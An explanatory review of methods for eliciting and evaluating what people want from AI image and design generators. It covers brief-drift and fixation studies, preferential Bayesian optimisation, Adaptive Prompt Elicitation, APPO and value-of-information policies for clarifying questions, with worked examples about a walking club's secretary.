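The cards are useful to an evaluator because they record the system's interpretation, and every correction a user makes is evidence of what she wants. Approval is weaker evidence, since she may accept a suggestion that would never have occurred to her.

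In the first study, 49% of the key features people listed were explicit in their briefs and 35% were implied. The other 16% were unrelated to the brief, contradicted it or were only weakly implied by it. People wrote these lists before any design existed, so the generated pictures cannot have caused the difference, although Hegemann and colleagues take it as a sign that intentions evolve as people work with generated designs. The search for reference pictures may have given people new ideas, or they may have left things out of the brief. Either way, an evaluator who relied on the brief alone would have missed or misread about one feature in six.

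### Finding something better, or settling

Satisfaction depends on more than the quality of the result. In Cavallin and Spagnol's study, the five designers who used AI mainly as an adviser rated their satisfaction 3.2 out of 5 on average. The ten who also used it to generate images averaged 2.3, although professors rated their designs 1.1 points higher for aesthetic quality. Frustration with keeping the images consistent may explain their lower satisfaction.

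In the second ToMigo study, one user of the chat interface changed their mind about a bar on a beach after seeing the first picture, deciding it was neither beautiful nor realistic. "So I accepted the system's design," the user said, adding later that they had come to want to express a relaxing atmosphere. Hegemann and colleagues describe this as a change for the better, and it may have been, but a user who had given up on the bar could have said much the same.

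In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026), participants proposed putting digital displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails. When they saw pictures of such places, they questioned whether they would want to live there. The generator had followed their request, and seeing the result showed them what was wrong with the request. Facilitators also helped participants separate their own ideas from features that the generator seemed to have added, which is a good practice for evaluators too.

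Settling is easiest to recognise when someone starts with a definite picture. In *I Prompt, it Generates, we Negotiate* (2025), people who based illustrated stories on their own memories were often disappointed at first by how little the images resembled what they remembered, then adapted their expectations to what the generator could do. Peng, Mackay and Koch write that designers often have to settle for a plausible but less than ideal version and correct it by hand. They also describe work drifting gradually from the original intent over repeated rounds of generation. A person may accept the result without having decided to change direction.

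An example can also narrow people's ideas without their realising it, which is called fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with some design experience 20 minutes to sketch characters for a chatbot. Everyone first saw an example with 14 distinctive features. A third then worked unaided, a third could search for images, and a third could use the 2023 version of the image generator Midjourney. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical unaided sketch repeated about 24% of the example's features, compared with 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. Both kinds of help seem to have increased copying, but the difference between them is too small to attribute the increase to AI in particular.

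Some participants stopped following the example and began following Midjourney's pictures, a shift the researchers call fixation displacement. Their fixation score doesn't capture this because it counts only features copied from the original example. Highly finished pictures may make the problem worse. *Inkspire* (2025) cites earlier design research in which such pictures caused more fixation than rough sketches did, so starting with rough drafts may help.

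People cannot always say accurately afterwards why they changed their minds. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the picture a person has chosen for one they rejected. Many people fail to notice the swap and then give reasons for a choice they never made. Dorst and Cross also warn that designers' later accounts of their creative moments may be unreliable. It is better to record people's reasons when they change their minds, along with the draft that prompted the change.

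With enough participants, an evaluator can also test for anchoring by randomly assigning different first drafts to people with similar requests. If the wishes people state at the end tend to resemble the draft they saw first, the drafts have influenced them. The test doesn't show whether they welcomed that influence, so the evaluator has to ask each person about the changes.

### Recording the brief before and after

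Before seeing any output, the person writes a brief and lists what the result must be, do or contain. She gives each item a weight between 0 and 1, as in the poster checklist, and notes anything she has not decided. The evaluator dates the list and keeps it away from the system, which receives only the request the person chooses to send. If preferences form when people are asked about them, making this list may change what she wants. Open questions reduce this risk. A large study can also have some participants skip the list, to see whether their results differ.

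During the work, the person notes each change she asks for and why, before the next draft appears. *IdeaBlocks* (2025) is a precedent. Seven people each spent 40 minutes designing mascots and recorded what they intended, what they did and how well the results matched. They produced 158 records, about one per person every two minutes. Writing a full explanation that often would interrupt most people's work, so it makes sense to ask for more detail only about changes that matter.

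*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) sorts these changes into three kinds. Someone who wants a picture of a coffee shop may ask for it to be brighter, which changes only the picture. She may ask for several rough versions before choosing one to refine, which changes the procedure. Or she may decide that the picture should serve a different purpose, which changes the target. Only a change of target needs a full reason recorded. The evaluator can note whether she found something she liked better, learned a relevant fact (such as that the embroiderer has only one colour of thread), or gave up on something she still wanted.

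At the end, she writes the brief and weights again in the same form, without looking at the first version. The evaluator then compares the two lists with her and asks about every item that has appeared, disappeared or changed in weight. For a new item, the log should show whether it came from her or from a draft. For an item that has disappeared, the evaluator can ask, "If the system could have done this easily, would you still want it?" If a lot depends on the answer, a designer can make a second version that includes the missing feature and let her choose between the two. Repeating the questions a week later is also worthwhile, because experiments on decision-making have found that preferences that shift during a choice can soon shift back.

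Suppose the secretary uses an image generator to make the cover of a membership leaflet. Her two lists and the final cover compare as follows.

| What the cover should have | Weight before | Weight after | In the final cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who look like ordinary walkers | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| The words "Sunday walks, all welcome" | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| The town's own hill, with its chapel | 0.8 | Not listed | No |
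| The look of a watercolour | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| The walkers stopping for tea | Not listed | 0.8 | Yes |

The weights on each list add up to 3.0. The cover scores (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3.0 = 0.73 against the first list, because it lacks the hill, and 3.0/3.0 = 1.00 against the second, because it has everything on that list.

The reason for the difference is in the log. The second draft happened to show the walkers sitting on a wall with a flask, and the secretary wrote, "Keep the tea. It's why half of us come." This was better than what she had planned. From the fourth draft to the seventh, she asked for the hill with the chapel but kept getting invented hills. After the seventh she gave up and wrote, "Any hill will do."

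The evaluator asks whether she would still want the real hill if the system could draw it, and she says she would, just as much as before. The hill goes back on the second list with its weight of 0.8, so the total becomes 3.8 and the cover scores 3.0/3.8 = 0.79. This is the fairest of the three scores because it gives the system credit for the tea and counts the missing hill against it. A developer who saw only the score of 1.00 would have no reason to work on drawing real places.

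If she had answered that the tea made the hill unnecessary, the 1.00 would still be valid, and the 0.73 would reflect only the change in her idea.

A result can also score well against the first list and poorly against the second. This happened with the displays in the design workshops, where people got what they had asked for and realised they didn't want it. In such cases, the evaluator should give the person another round before judging the system, because she has only just learned from the first picture what to ask for.

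## Learning preferences from choices between examples

The secretary had never thought of asking for the tea break, but she recognised it as right for her leaflet as soon as she saw it. Asking for something in words requires a person to think of it, describe it and guess what the generator will produce from the description, while choosing from a set of pictures only requires comparing them. Wen and colleagues designed their elicitation system around this difference, which they link to people generally finding it easier to recognise things than to produce them. The advantage is probably greatest for light, mood and style, where people have clear reactions but few exact words.

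According to *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020), choosing is easier than giving scores partly because a person can rate a design reliably only if she knows what else is possible, and at the start of a job she usually doesn't. A picture she scores 8 out of 10 in the first minute may seem worth a 5 once she has seen better ones. A choice between two pictures is less likely to change because it concerns only those two. Choosing can also supply more data, since someone who picks one picture from nine has in effect compared it with eight others.

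The drawback is that a choice doesn't show the reason for it. If the secretary prefers a poster with evening sun and three walkers to one with a grey sky and five walkers, she may care about the light, the number of people or something else. Methods for learning from choices differ mainly in how they infer the reason.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

A club secretary wants to make a dull photograph of a Sunday walk look inviting on the club's web page. Photo software gives her sliders for brightness, contrast, colour and so on. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) points out that ten sliders with ten positions each allow ten billion combinations. Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches these combinations by showing her a few versions at a time and asking which she likes best.

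The method assumes that each combination of slider positions *x* has a hidden utility *g(x)*, meaning how much she would like the result. The software cannot compute *g* and she could not write it down, so the software estimates it from her choices. It usually does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every combination an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. The model assumes that similar combinations have similar utilities, so each choice also changes the estimates for combinations close to the ones she compared. The uncertainty stays large for combinations unlike any she has seen.

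To learn from a choice, the software needs to know how likely that choice would be under different utilities. It uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to any number of options:

P(she picks version i) = exp(gᵢ)/Σ exp(gⱼ)

Suppose the software shows a warm, a neutral and a cool version of the photograph, and considers only two possibilities, which it treats as equally likely. Either she likes warmth, and the utilities are 1, 0 and −1, or she likes coolness, and they are −1, 0 and 1. She picks the warm version. If she likes warmth, the probability of that choice is 2.72/(2.72 + 1 + 0.37) = 0.67. If she likes coolness, it is 0.37/4.09 = 0.09. The probability that she likes warmth therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.67/(0.67 + 0.09), or about 0.88. It doesn't reach 1, because the model gives some probability to a choice that goes against her preference. A Gaussian process extends the same update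 to a continuous range of possible utilities.

The software then has to decide what to show next. A common rule is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement over her favourite so far:

EI(x) = E[max(0, g(x) − g(favourite))]

Suppose that one new version is certain to be 0.1 better than the favourite, while another is equally likely to be 0.6 better or 0.8 worse. The second is worse on average, but if it turns out badly, she keeps her favourite and loses only a few seconds, so the rule counts the bad outcome as zero. The expected improvement is 0.1 for the safe version and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the risky one, so the software shows her the risky one. As her choices accumulate and the uncertainty shrinks, the software takes fewer such risks and the search settles around what she likes.

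Koyama and colleagues trace this approach to a 2007 method by Eric Brochu and colleagues, in which the user compared two versions at a time. In 2017, Koyama and others replaced the pair with a single slider that ran from the current favourite to the setting with the highest expected improvement, and the user stopped where the picture looked best. Sequential Gallery, the 2020 version, adds a second direction and shows the resulting plane as a grid of pictures with the favourite in the middle. Clicking on a picture zooms in on similar ones, and after four clicks the software updates its estimate of the user's preferences and builds a new grid. In simulations with known utilities, the grid consistently got closer to the best setting than the single slider after the same number of rounds.

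Six people, five of them novices, also used Sequential Gallery to improve two photographs each by adjusting 12 colour settings. In 11 of the 12 tasks, they said they were satisfied within 15 rounds. They needed 5.36 rounds on average, at about 15 seconds each, or about 80 seconds of choosing. That is quick for adjusting 12 settings, but nobody in the study used ordinary sliders, so the study doesn't show how much time the gallery saved.

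A new user's first few rounds of choices are inefficient because the software knows nothing about her preferences. Li and colleagues' method, Meta-PO, shortens this stage by using stored models of earlier users' preferences. It gives most weight to the models that agree with the new user's choices, and phases them all out as she makes more choices. People adjusting a photograph to a theme such as "warm" were satisfied after 5.86 rounds, compared with 9.54 without the earlier data. When the earlier users had worked on other themes, people needed 7.41 rounds. Relying on earlier users saves time but may bias the results toward their tastes, a trade-off that also arises with reward models fitted to one person. An evaluator should therefore check separately whether people with unusual preferences stop early at results that reflect other users' tastes instead of their own.

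Preferential Bayesian optimisation suits tasks that already have a moderate number of continuous settings. Koyama and colleagues note that it performs poorly with more than about 20 settings and that their version cannot handle discrete choices such as fonts or layouts. Skilled users may also resent having no direct control. The one expert in the six-person study also wanted to move the sliders directly, and *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) argues that entirely system-led optimisation often overlooks a designer's intuition and experience.

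### Adaptive Prompt Elicitation

In Wen and colleagues' system, Adaptive Prompt Elicitation (APE), a language model builds a list of what the client might care about as the work goes on, because a request for a new picture comes with no such list and no sliders to adjust.

The secretary asks for a poster of walkers on a hill, to hang in the village hall. APE records what she has specified as pairs of features and values, such as "setting: a hill". The language model proposes features she hasn't specified, including the style and the frame colour, with a few options for each. It also generates several complete descriptions of posters, all consistent with what she has said. Wen and colleagues treat these as samples of her possible intent. If five of ten samples are watercolours, three are flat graphics and two are photographs, those styles have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

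APE measures how uncertain each answer is by its Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy for style is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. The frame has four equally likely colours, so its entropy is 2 bits. APE then multiplies each feature's entropy by an importance weight, similar to those in the poster checklist, and asks about the feature with the highest score.

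| Feature | Probabilities | Entropy | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.49 bits | 0.9 | 1.34 |
| Frame colour | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 0.3 | 0.60 |

Entropy alone would put the frame first, because its colour is harder to guess. The weights reverse the order, so APE asks about style. It generates one picture for each option, using the same random starting point and changing only the words for style, so that the pictures differ as little as possible in other ways. The secretary clicks on the watercolour, or on "Other" if she wants to describe something else.

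Her answer goes on the list, and the language model generates new samples, all watercolours. This can change the probabilities of features she hasn't been asked about. If eight of the ten new samples have a white frame, one a green frame and one a brown frame, the entropy of frame colour falls to 0.92 bits and its score to 0.28. If the walkers are equally likely to be moving or resting, and that feature has a weight of 0.8, a question about it would score 0.80 and come next. She can edit the list at any time, and when she asks for a picture, the language model turns the list into a detailed prompt.

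The score only roughly approximates the value of information, which is how much the secretary's answer improves the expected result. Entropy depends partly on how finely the language model divides the options. If the model offered only a light or a dark frame, with equal probability, the score for frame colour would drop from 0.60 to 0.30, although she would care about the frame as much as before.

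### What the tests of APE found

Wen and colleagues first tested APE with simulated users. The simulated user could see a target picture for the 30 everyday image tasks in DesignBench, and had a detailed reference prompt for 29 professional design tasks from IDEA-Bench. Each session allowed up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every task five times. They compared APE with the original request and with questions that a language model chose without the entropy rule. The table shows how similar the final pictures were to the reference pictures, as measured by DINOv2 embeddings.

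| | DesignBench | IDEA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.664 | 0.471 |
| Questions without the entropy rule | 0.676 | 0.596 |
| APE | 0.679 | 0.613 |

On IDEA-Bench, APE raised similarity by 30%. Automatically rewriting the request without asking questions reached a similarity of only 0.513, so most of the gain depended on the answers. On DesignBench, the improvement was about 2%. Wen and colleagues suggest that APE helps more with complex tasks. The original requests on IDEA-Bench also left more room for improvement. In addition, an image generator from the same family as the one being tested made IDEA-Bench's reference pictures, using the same prompt that the simulated user was given. Learning the prompt's contents from the simulated user was therefore likely to bring the pictures close to the references.

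The entropy rule contributed little to the final scores. Asking questions without it produced 0.125 of the 0.142 gain on IDEA-Bench, or 88%. The remaining 0.017 is small compared with the 95% confidence interval of ±0.14 around each average. With the rule, APE scored higher on interiors (0.671 against 0.622) but lower on business cards (0.499 against 0.577). APE's scores also rose faster in the early rounds, so the rule may help more when a client will answer four questions but not fifteen.

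In the study, 128 people designed things such as a logo, an outfit or their ideal room. Half used APE and half wrote and revised prompts by hand, for up to 15 minutes. APE's 19.8% advantage in perceived alignment comes from a questionnaire on which it scored 21.84 out of 28 and manual prompting scored 18.23. Several of the questionnaire's statements concern the system's help more than the picture, such as "The system helped me clarify what I wanted from the image." The result is therefore good evidence that people felt better understood and supported, but weaker evidence that the pictures were 19.8% closer to what they wanted.

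People using APE were satisfied after an average of 4.88 rounds of image generation, compared with 8.06 for those prompting by hand. They also answered about 11 questions each, so clicking replaced some of the waiting and rewriting. Their reported workload was not significantly different. They rated 53% of the questions as useful, and some wanted to skip questions or go back.

APE may be especially helpful to beginners. Among people prompting by hand, those who used image generators at least weekly gave higher alignment ratings than the rest (19.73 against 17.56), while with APE the two groups' ratings were almost equal. The change in this gap between the two methods was not statistically significant, so a larger study would have to confirm it.

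The human study compared APE only with manual prompting, so its results support asking people visual questions but not any particular way of choosing them. An organisation building such a tool could reasonably start by letting a language model choose the questions on its own, and add the entropy rule only if its own tests show that the rule helps people reach a good result sooner.

### Learning from whole pictures

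APE finds out why someone chose a picture by varying one feature at a time. Another approach lets people choose between whole pictures and then infers what they liked. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) describes an early version, which shows the results of two prompts, asks which is better and uses the answer to select the next pair. Its image test had no human users and used similarity to a target picture as a stand-in for human preference. The method also chooses from a ready-made list of prompts, so it cannot find a preference that no prompt on the list expresses.

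*Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) presents a method called APPO. The user types a short request that names everything the picture must contain, and then only clicks on pictures. APPO keeps the named objects fixed and searches for the right mood, style and details.

In the first round, a language model writes nine very different versions of the request, and the generator makes a picture from each. Suppose the secretary selects two pictures, both with soft evening light. APPO keeps their prompts for the next round, so that she can always return to them, and fills the other seven places with new prompts. For three of these, the language model compares the selected prompts with the rejected ones, describes what seems to make the difference, and rewrites rejected prompts to match. For the other four, it combines the selected prompts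 and changes some of the details. If the rewritten prompts are very similar to the selected ones, it makes larger changes so that the search doesn't get stuck. A final check restores any missing required objects.

Li and colleagues tested these steps with simulated preferences, again based on similarity to a target. The full method improved similarity by 19.64% over simple paraphrasing. The improvement fell to 9.87% without the step that rewrites rejected prompts, and to 9.38% without the step that combines and alters selected prompts. Using what a person has already chosen seems to be about as important as looking for things she hasn't yet seen.

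They then had 16 people, aged 24 to 28, use APPO and three other tools, both to match a target picture and to make a picture of their own. With APPO, people were satisfied in fewer than four rounds on average, versus more than six with PromptCharm, a tool for editing prompts. APPO also took less time than a tool that relied on written feedback and one that asked questions in words, and people reported less mental effort with it than with any of the others. But they felt less able to express themselves. The researchers stopped timing when a person pressed "satisfactory", so someone who settled early for a picture that was only close to what they wanted counted as a quick success.

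People failed to get a satisfactory picture with APPO in two of 32 attempts, both when working on their own ideas. One wanted Jörmungandr, the serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember its name and described it only as a big, coiled creature with sharp teeth. APPO never found it, because it depends on the user naming the main objects. The other person kept selecting pictures that each had one desired feature, hoping to combine them later. Those pictures also had unwanted features, and APPO couldn't identify which features had prompted the selection.

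The second failure shows that the main advantage of APE's narrower questions is that they make it much clearer what an answer refers to. But users have to answer questions about things they may not care about. APPO is likely to be quicker when users respond to an overall look, such as soft light with muted colours, and slower when they want the sky from one picture and the figures from another, though neither study compared the two. APE's list, like ToMigo's cards, also gives an evaluator a record of how the system has understood the client.

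### Wishes that change and answers that mislead

Preferential Bayesian optimisation, APE and APPO all treat a person's choices as evidence about one fixed set of wishes. Koyama and colleagues state this assumption, yet one of their six participants reported choosing "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". Li and colleagues count any change of intention during APPO as a new task. If the secretary first chooses dramatic skies and then decides they would put beginners off, her early choices still bias the search towards dramatic skies.

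One remedy is to give old choices less weight. If a choice keeps 70% of its weight from each round to the next, after five rounds it counts for 17% (0.7⁵) as much as a new one. But the secretary would then have to keep repeating preferences that haven't changed. Editing a list, as in APE, is more direct, provided she notices which entry is out of date.

An evaluator can check whether people's preferences changed during a session by repeating some early pairs of pictures at the end. People also reverse close choices at random, so it helps to repeat a few other pairs after only a minute or two. If people reverse a clearly larger share of their choices at the end than after the short gap, their preferences have probably changed.

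The questions may change what people ask for. One person in Wen and colleagues' study asked for a large bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed and big windows. After six rounds, the 21-word request had become a 160-word prompt that included pastel murals, pop art and strip lighting under the furniture. Wen and colleagues describe this as discovering preferences, and one participant did say, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." But a person who has to choose between four murals may also end up with one she didn't need. Offering "no preference" and "leave this out" as answers would help to distinguish preferences that the questions reveal from details that they introduce.

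People make mistakes even when their wishes stay the same, and the methods differ in how well they handle these mistakes. The choice model in preferential Bayesian optimisation allows for error, so in the example a warm choice still left a 12% chance that the secretary liked coolness. APE's rule assumes that a clear answer removes all uncertainty about a feature. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being right, a person's first ten answers would all be right in only 35% of sessions (0.9¹⁰). Simulated users with a written target are likely to make fewer errors than tired or hurried people, so simulations probably overstate how quickly the methods converge.

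A picture can also misrepresent the option it illustrates. The secretary might reject the watercolour because the generator gave one of the walkers three legs, and APE would record a dislike of watercolours. In the human study, people chose "Other" for under 5% of their answers. Wen and colleagues say this could mean that the options covered most of what people wanted, or that typing an alternative was too much trouble.

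### Importance weights and probabilities guessed by a model

APE's order of questions depends on the language model's estimates. The model gives frame colour a weight of 0.3, which puts it well after style. But if the hall's committee has insisted that the frame match its oak panelling, the secretary might give frame colour a weight of 0.8. Its score would then be 1.6, and APE should ask about it first. A wrong order matters if she stops after a few answers, but it does little harm in a long session because APE eventually reaches the question.

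A confident wrong guess about the options is more serious. The language model's training data probably includes many pictures of lean, athletic hikers, so the model might put them in 19 of 20 sampled posters and ordinary walkers in only one. The entropy of that feature is 0.29 bits, so even with the maximum weight of 1.0 it scores 0.29, less than half the original score for frame colour. APE would ask about the frame before asking about the secretary's main concern. This will tend to happen to any client whose most important wish is unusual, a particular problem in creative work because people often want something that stands out. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have cultural and aesthetic biases, and they rely on users to notice and correct them in the list. A simple safeguard is to ask at the start what the person most wants to avoid, since the secretary would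 probably have mentioned athletes.

An evaluator can use logs of real sessions to test the probabilities by checking how often people choose options to which the language model gave a probability of about 0.9. If people choose them much less often than 90% of the time, the model is overconfident and APE is skipping questions it should ask. Wen and colleagues report no separate test of the importance weights. To test these, the evaluator can set them all to 1 for a random half of the participants, stop everyone after the same small number of questions, and compare how well the two groups think the pictures match what they wanted.

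## Deciding what to ask and when to stop

APE ranks questions by uncertainty and importance, but the ranking doesn't show whether even the top question is worth the secretary's time. Deciding that requires a clarifying-question policy, a system's rule for whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop. An image generator that always draws without asking first has a crude policy of this kind. A better policy weighs how much an answer would improve the result against the effort of giving it.

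### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better an answer makes the expected result. In a slightly simplified form of the formula that M R and colleagues use, the value of a question *q* is

V(q) = E over answers a [max over y of E(U(y) | a)] − max over y of E(U(y))

Here *y* is any result the system could deliver, and *U(y)* is how good that result would be for the person. The last term is the highest expected *U(y)* the system can achieve with the information it already has. The term before it is the highest expected *U(y)* it can achieve after getting an answer, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by their probability.

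Suppose the logo generator is choosing between the walkers and the ridge. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the secretary wants the walkers and a 0.4 probability that she wants the ridge. The logo she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If the generator doesn't ask, it should deliver the walkers, for an expected value of 0.6. If it asks and she answers reliably, it always delivers the right logo, for a value of 1. Her answer is therefore worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

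She may not answer reliably, perhaps because she has only a verbal description of each logo. Suppose her answer is right 80% of the time. The probability that she wants the walkers and says so is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that she wants the ridge and says so is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A generator that follows her answer is right with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80, so asking is now worth 0.20.

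| Probability of walkers and ridge | Expected result without asking | Value of a reliable answer | Value of an answer that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

When the generator already assigns a 95% probability to the walkers, even a reliable answer is worth only 0.05. The less reliable answer is worth nothing, because it cannot change what the generator should deliver. If she said "the ridge", the probability that she wanted it would rise only to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or 0.17, and the generator should still deliver the walkers.

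The generator should ask only if the value of the answer outweighs the burden on her of giving it. If she would accept a 10-point higher risk of getting the wrong logo to be spared a question, that burden is 0.10. Asking is then worthwhile in both cases in the first row of the table and in neither case in the second.

The value of asking also depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. A wrong logo on her screen takes her a few seconds to fix with a second attempt. If that is a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, and the two possibilities have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a reliable answer is worth only 0.04, so the generator should draw first and let her react. Once the embroiderer is about to start on the caps, the loss is 1 again and the question is well worth asking.

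Valuing questions one at a time can underrate those that lead to others. The answer to "Will the logo appear on anything besides paper?" may not change the design by itself, but it reveals that the logo will also go on caps, and asking about the caps reveals that it will be stitched in a single colour of thread.

In practice, a system doesn't know the probabilities, the utilities or how much a question would burden the person, so it has to estimate them or learn a way of asking questions that doesn't require them.

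### Policies written as instructions

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) took an early approach, using a language model to turn each request into a "belief graph" of the things that might be in the picture, with their attributes and relations. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 35% chance of a fork, which the request never mentions, and a 9% chance that the food is American. Each item also has an importance score, and the user can edit the graph.

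The researchers built three agents that used this information differently. The formula agent multiplied importance by entropy, much as APE later did, and asked about the item with the highest score. The graph agent showed the whole graph to a language model and let it write the question. The principles agent gave the language model only the conversation and four principles: don't ask for anything the user has already said, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant to the request, and make the question easy to answer.

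Each agent put 15 questions to a simulated user who had a target picture. The principles agent did best on almost every automatic measure. On DesignBench, its images had an average similarity of 0.692 to the target, compared with 0.642 for the graph agent, 0.594 for the formula agent and 0.544 for an image made without questions. The formula agent's estimates were poor. It once asked whether the picture included a cake that the request had mentioned, probably because the language model had put the chance of a cake below 100%. The graph agent relied too heavily on the importance scores, even when they were wrong. A value-of-information calculation is only as good as the estimates it uses, and a language model may do better without one.

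Hahn and colleagues also report that people ranked an agent's image first in more than 80% of cases, but chance alone would give 75%, because each ranking contained three agents' images and one made without questions. On the DesignBench image collection, the image made without questions came first in 3% of rankings for style and 13% for content, far below the 25% expected by chance. On ImageInWords, a collection with long human-written descriptions, it came first for content in 22% of rankings, so the questions made little difference there.

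In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 55% said the number of attempts they needed frustrated them often or very often, and 91% thought clarifying questions could or probably would help. However, they were judging a description of the feature, without the experience of answering 15 questions.

### Judging a question by what comes after it

Language models often guess when they should ask. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this comes from how the models are trained. In standard preference training, raters compare possible next replies. They can easily prefer a complete answer based on an unfounded assumption to a question, because the question hasn't yet given the user anything.

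Their remedy is to wait one more exchange before judging. Several simulated users send the same ambiguous question but mean different things by it. A direct answer satisfies only those who meant what it assumes. If the model asks for clarification, each simulated user replies, the model answers each of them, and the clarifying question gets credit for every user who receives the answer they expected. In a tie, the direct answer wins because it saves a turn, which is a simple way to discourage unnecessary questions.

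The method scored 4–5% higher than standard preference training on how well its answers covered what different users meant, and 3% higher on judging when to ask. The test used short factual questions for which human annotators had already listed the possible answers. Nobody has a complete list of what the secretary might mean by "a simple logo", so a version for creative work would have to sample possible intents, as APE does.

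Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. To score a possible reply, they have a simulated user continue the conversation from that point, and average the scores of the resulting conversations:

score = closeness to the target + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

A model judge rates the interactivity. Tokens are words or parts of words, and λ sets how heavily longer conversations are penalized. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so it cannot dominate the other terms. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between better results and the computation needed to simulate the conversations.

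Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the ordinary model it was based on, and people took 10.4% less time. People took longest with the third assistant, which was the ordinary model instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Someone using the trained assistant also had to repeat information.

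The participants chose from set topics and started with only a rough idea, which is closer to ordinary creative work than copying a target. But they all had to take at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show when they would have stopped.

Training a model to ask more can also make it ask when it shouldn't. On a separate set of questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, Wu and colleagues' assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. Evaluators should report both rates, because a system that always asks for clarification would score perfectly on the ambiguous questions alone.

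### Counting the effort of each answer

Describing a mood from scratch is harder than saying yes or no, but a penalty on length treats all words alike. *Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the effort of answering. Its system, A-MPQC, plans several questions ahead and revises the plan as the person answers or rejects them. It favours formats that take little effort to answer, such as yes-or-no questions.

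In tests on web pages and advertising banners, A-MPQC produced designs closer to the user's intent, with less estimated effort, than systems that used only open questions or only multiple choice. A language model simulated the answers and estimated the effort, so the tests don't establish whether people find the conversation easier.

Easy questions also yield less information. If the secretary's logo could have any of eight equally likely moods, finding the right one takes three yes-or-no questions, but a single open question might be enough. She may prefer to say "friendly, and not too sporty" straight away. An adaptive policy could begin with an open question and switch to choices if she hesitates or says she doesn't know.

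### Rewarding the recovery of hidden details

M R and colleagues use their hidden references to train an assistant as well as to test it. They took 479 long descriptions of photographs, each with at least 20 checkable details, and left 1 to 15 of those details out of each request. For example, one photograph shows a yellow road sign with a horse and buggy on it. The request mentions the sign, its pole and two birds nearby, but not the horse and buggy, the blue sky or the tree.

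The assistant, Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, then questions the simulated user. In training, it gets one question for each hidden detail. The simulated user is told to give one detail at a time, to ask for a more specific question if one is too open, and to say it has no preference about anything the description doesn't cover. The reward is the share of hidden details that appears in the assistant's final description of the picture, so six out of eight earns 0.75.

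This reward also credits questions that lead to better ones. Each question's value is the expected result after it minus the expected result before it. Adding up these values over a conversation cancels the intermediate results, leaving the expected result at the end minus the expected result at the start. A question that revealed nothing by itself but led to the horse and buggy therefore shares in the reward.

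For each request, the assistant holds 32 separate conversations. The group-centred training method compares each conversation's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group had only four conversations, in which the assistant recovered 2, 4, 4 and 6 of eight hidden details. The rewards would be 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, with an average of 0.50. Subtracting the average gives −0.25, 0, 0 and +0.25. The update then makes everything the assistant wrote in the best conversation slightly more likely and everything it wrote in the worst slightly less likely.

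Subtracting the group's average reward matters because the assistant can guess some details without asking. Most outdoor photographs taken in daylight show some sky, so nearly every conversation would get credit for including sky. That credit raises the average by about as much as it raises each reward, so the subtraction largely cancels it. The remaining differences come mostly from the questions.

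On 78 requests kept out of training, the assistant recovered the following shares of the hidden details.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient simulated user | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Before training, asking questions added about 13 percentage points to what the assistant achieved by guessing. After training, it added about 65, while guessing did not improve. So the assistant had learned to ask, rather than just memorising what photographs usually contain.

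Part of the gain came from getting more information from each answer. When M R and colleagues checked the simulated user's answers to the trained assistant, 31% contained two or more hidden details, although the instructions allowed only one. Nearly all the details were on the topic of the question, so the simulated user rarely volunteered unrelated information. But the training limited the number of questions and not their length, which gave the assistant an incentive to ask about broad topics. Its questions became more than 20 words longer on average.

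The assistant did not learn when to stop. When M R and colleagues let it decide, with a limit of twice as many questions as hidden details, it stopped too early and its average recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the trained assistant and the type of simulated user. This is unsurprising, since the training procedure set the number of questions and the assistant never practised deciding when to stop. Adding that decision to the training would not be enough, because a reward with no penalty for asking would probably teach it to use every question available.

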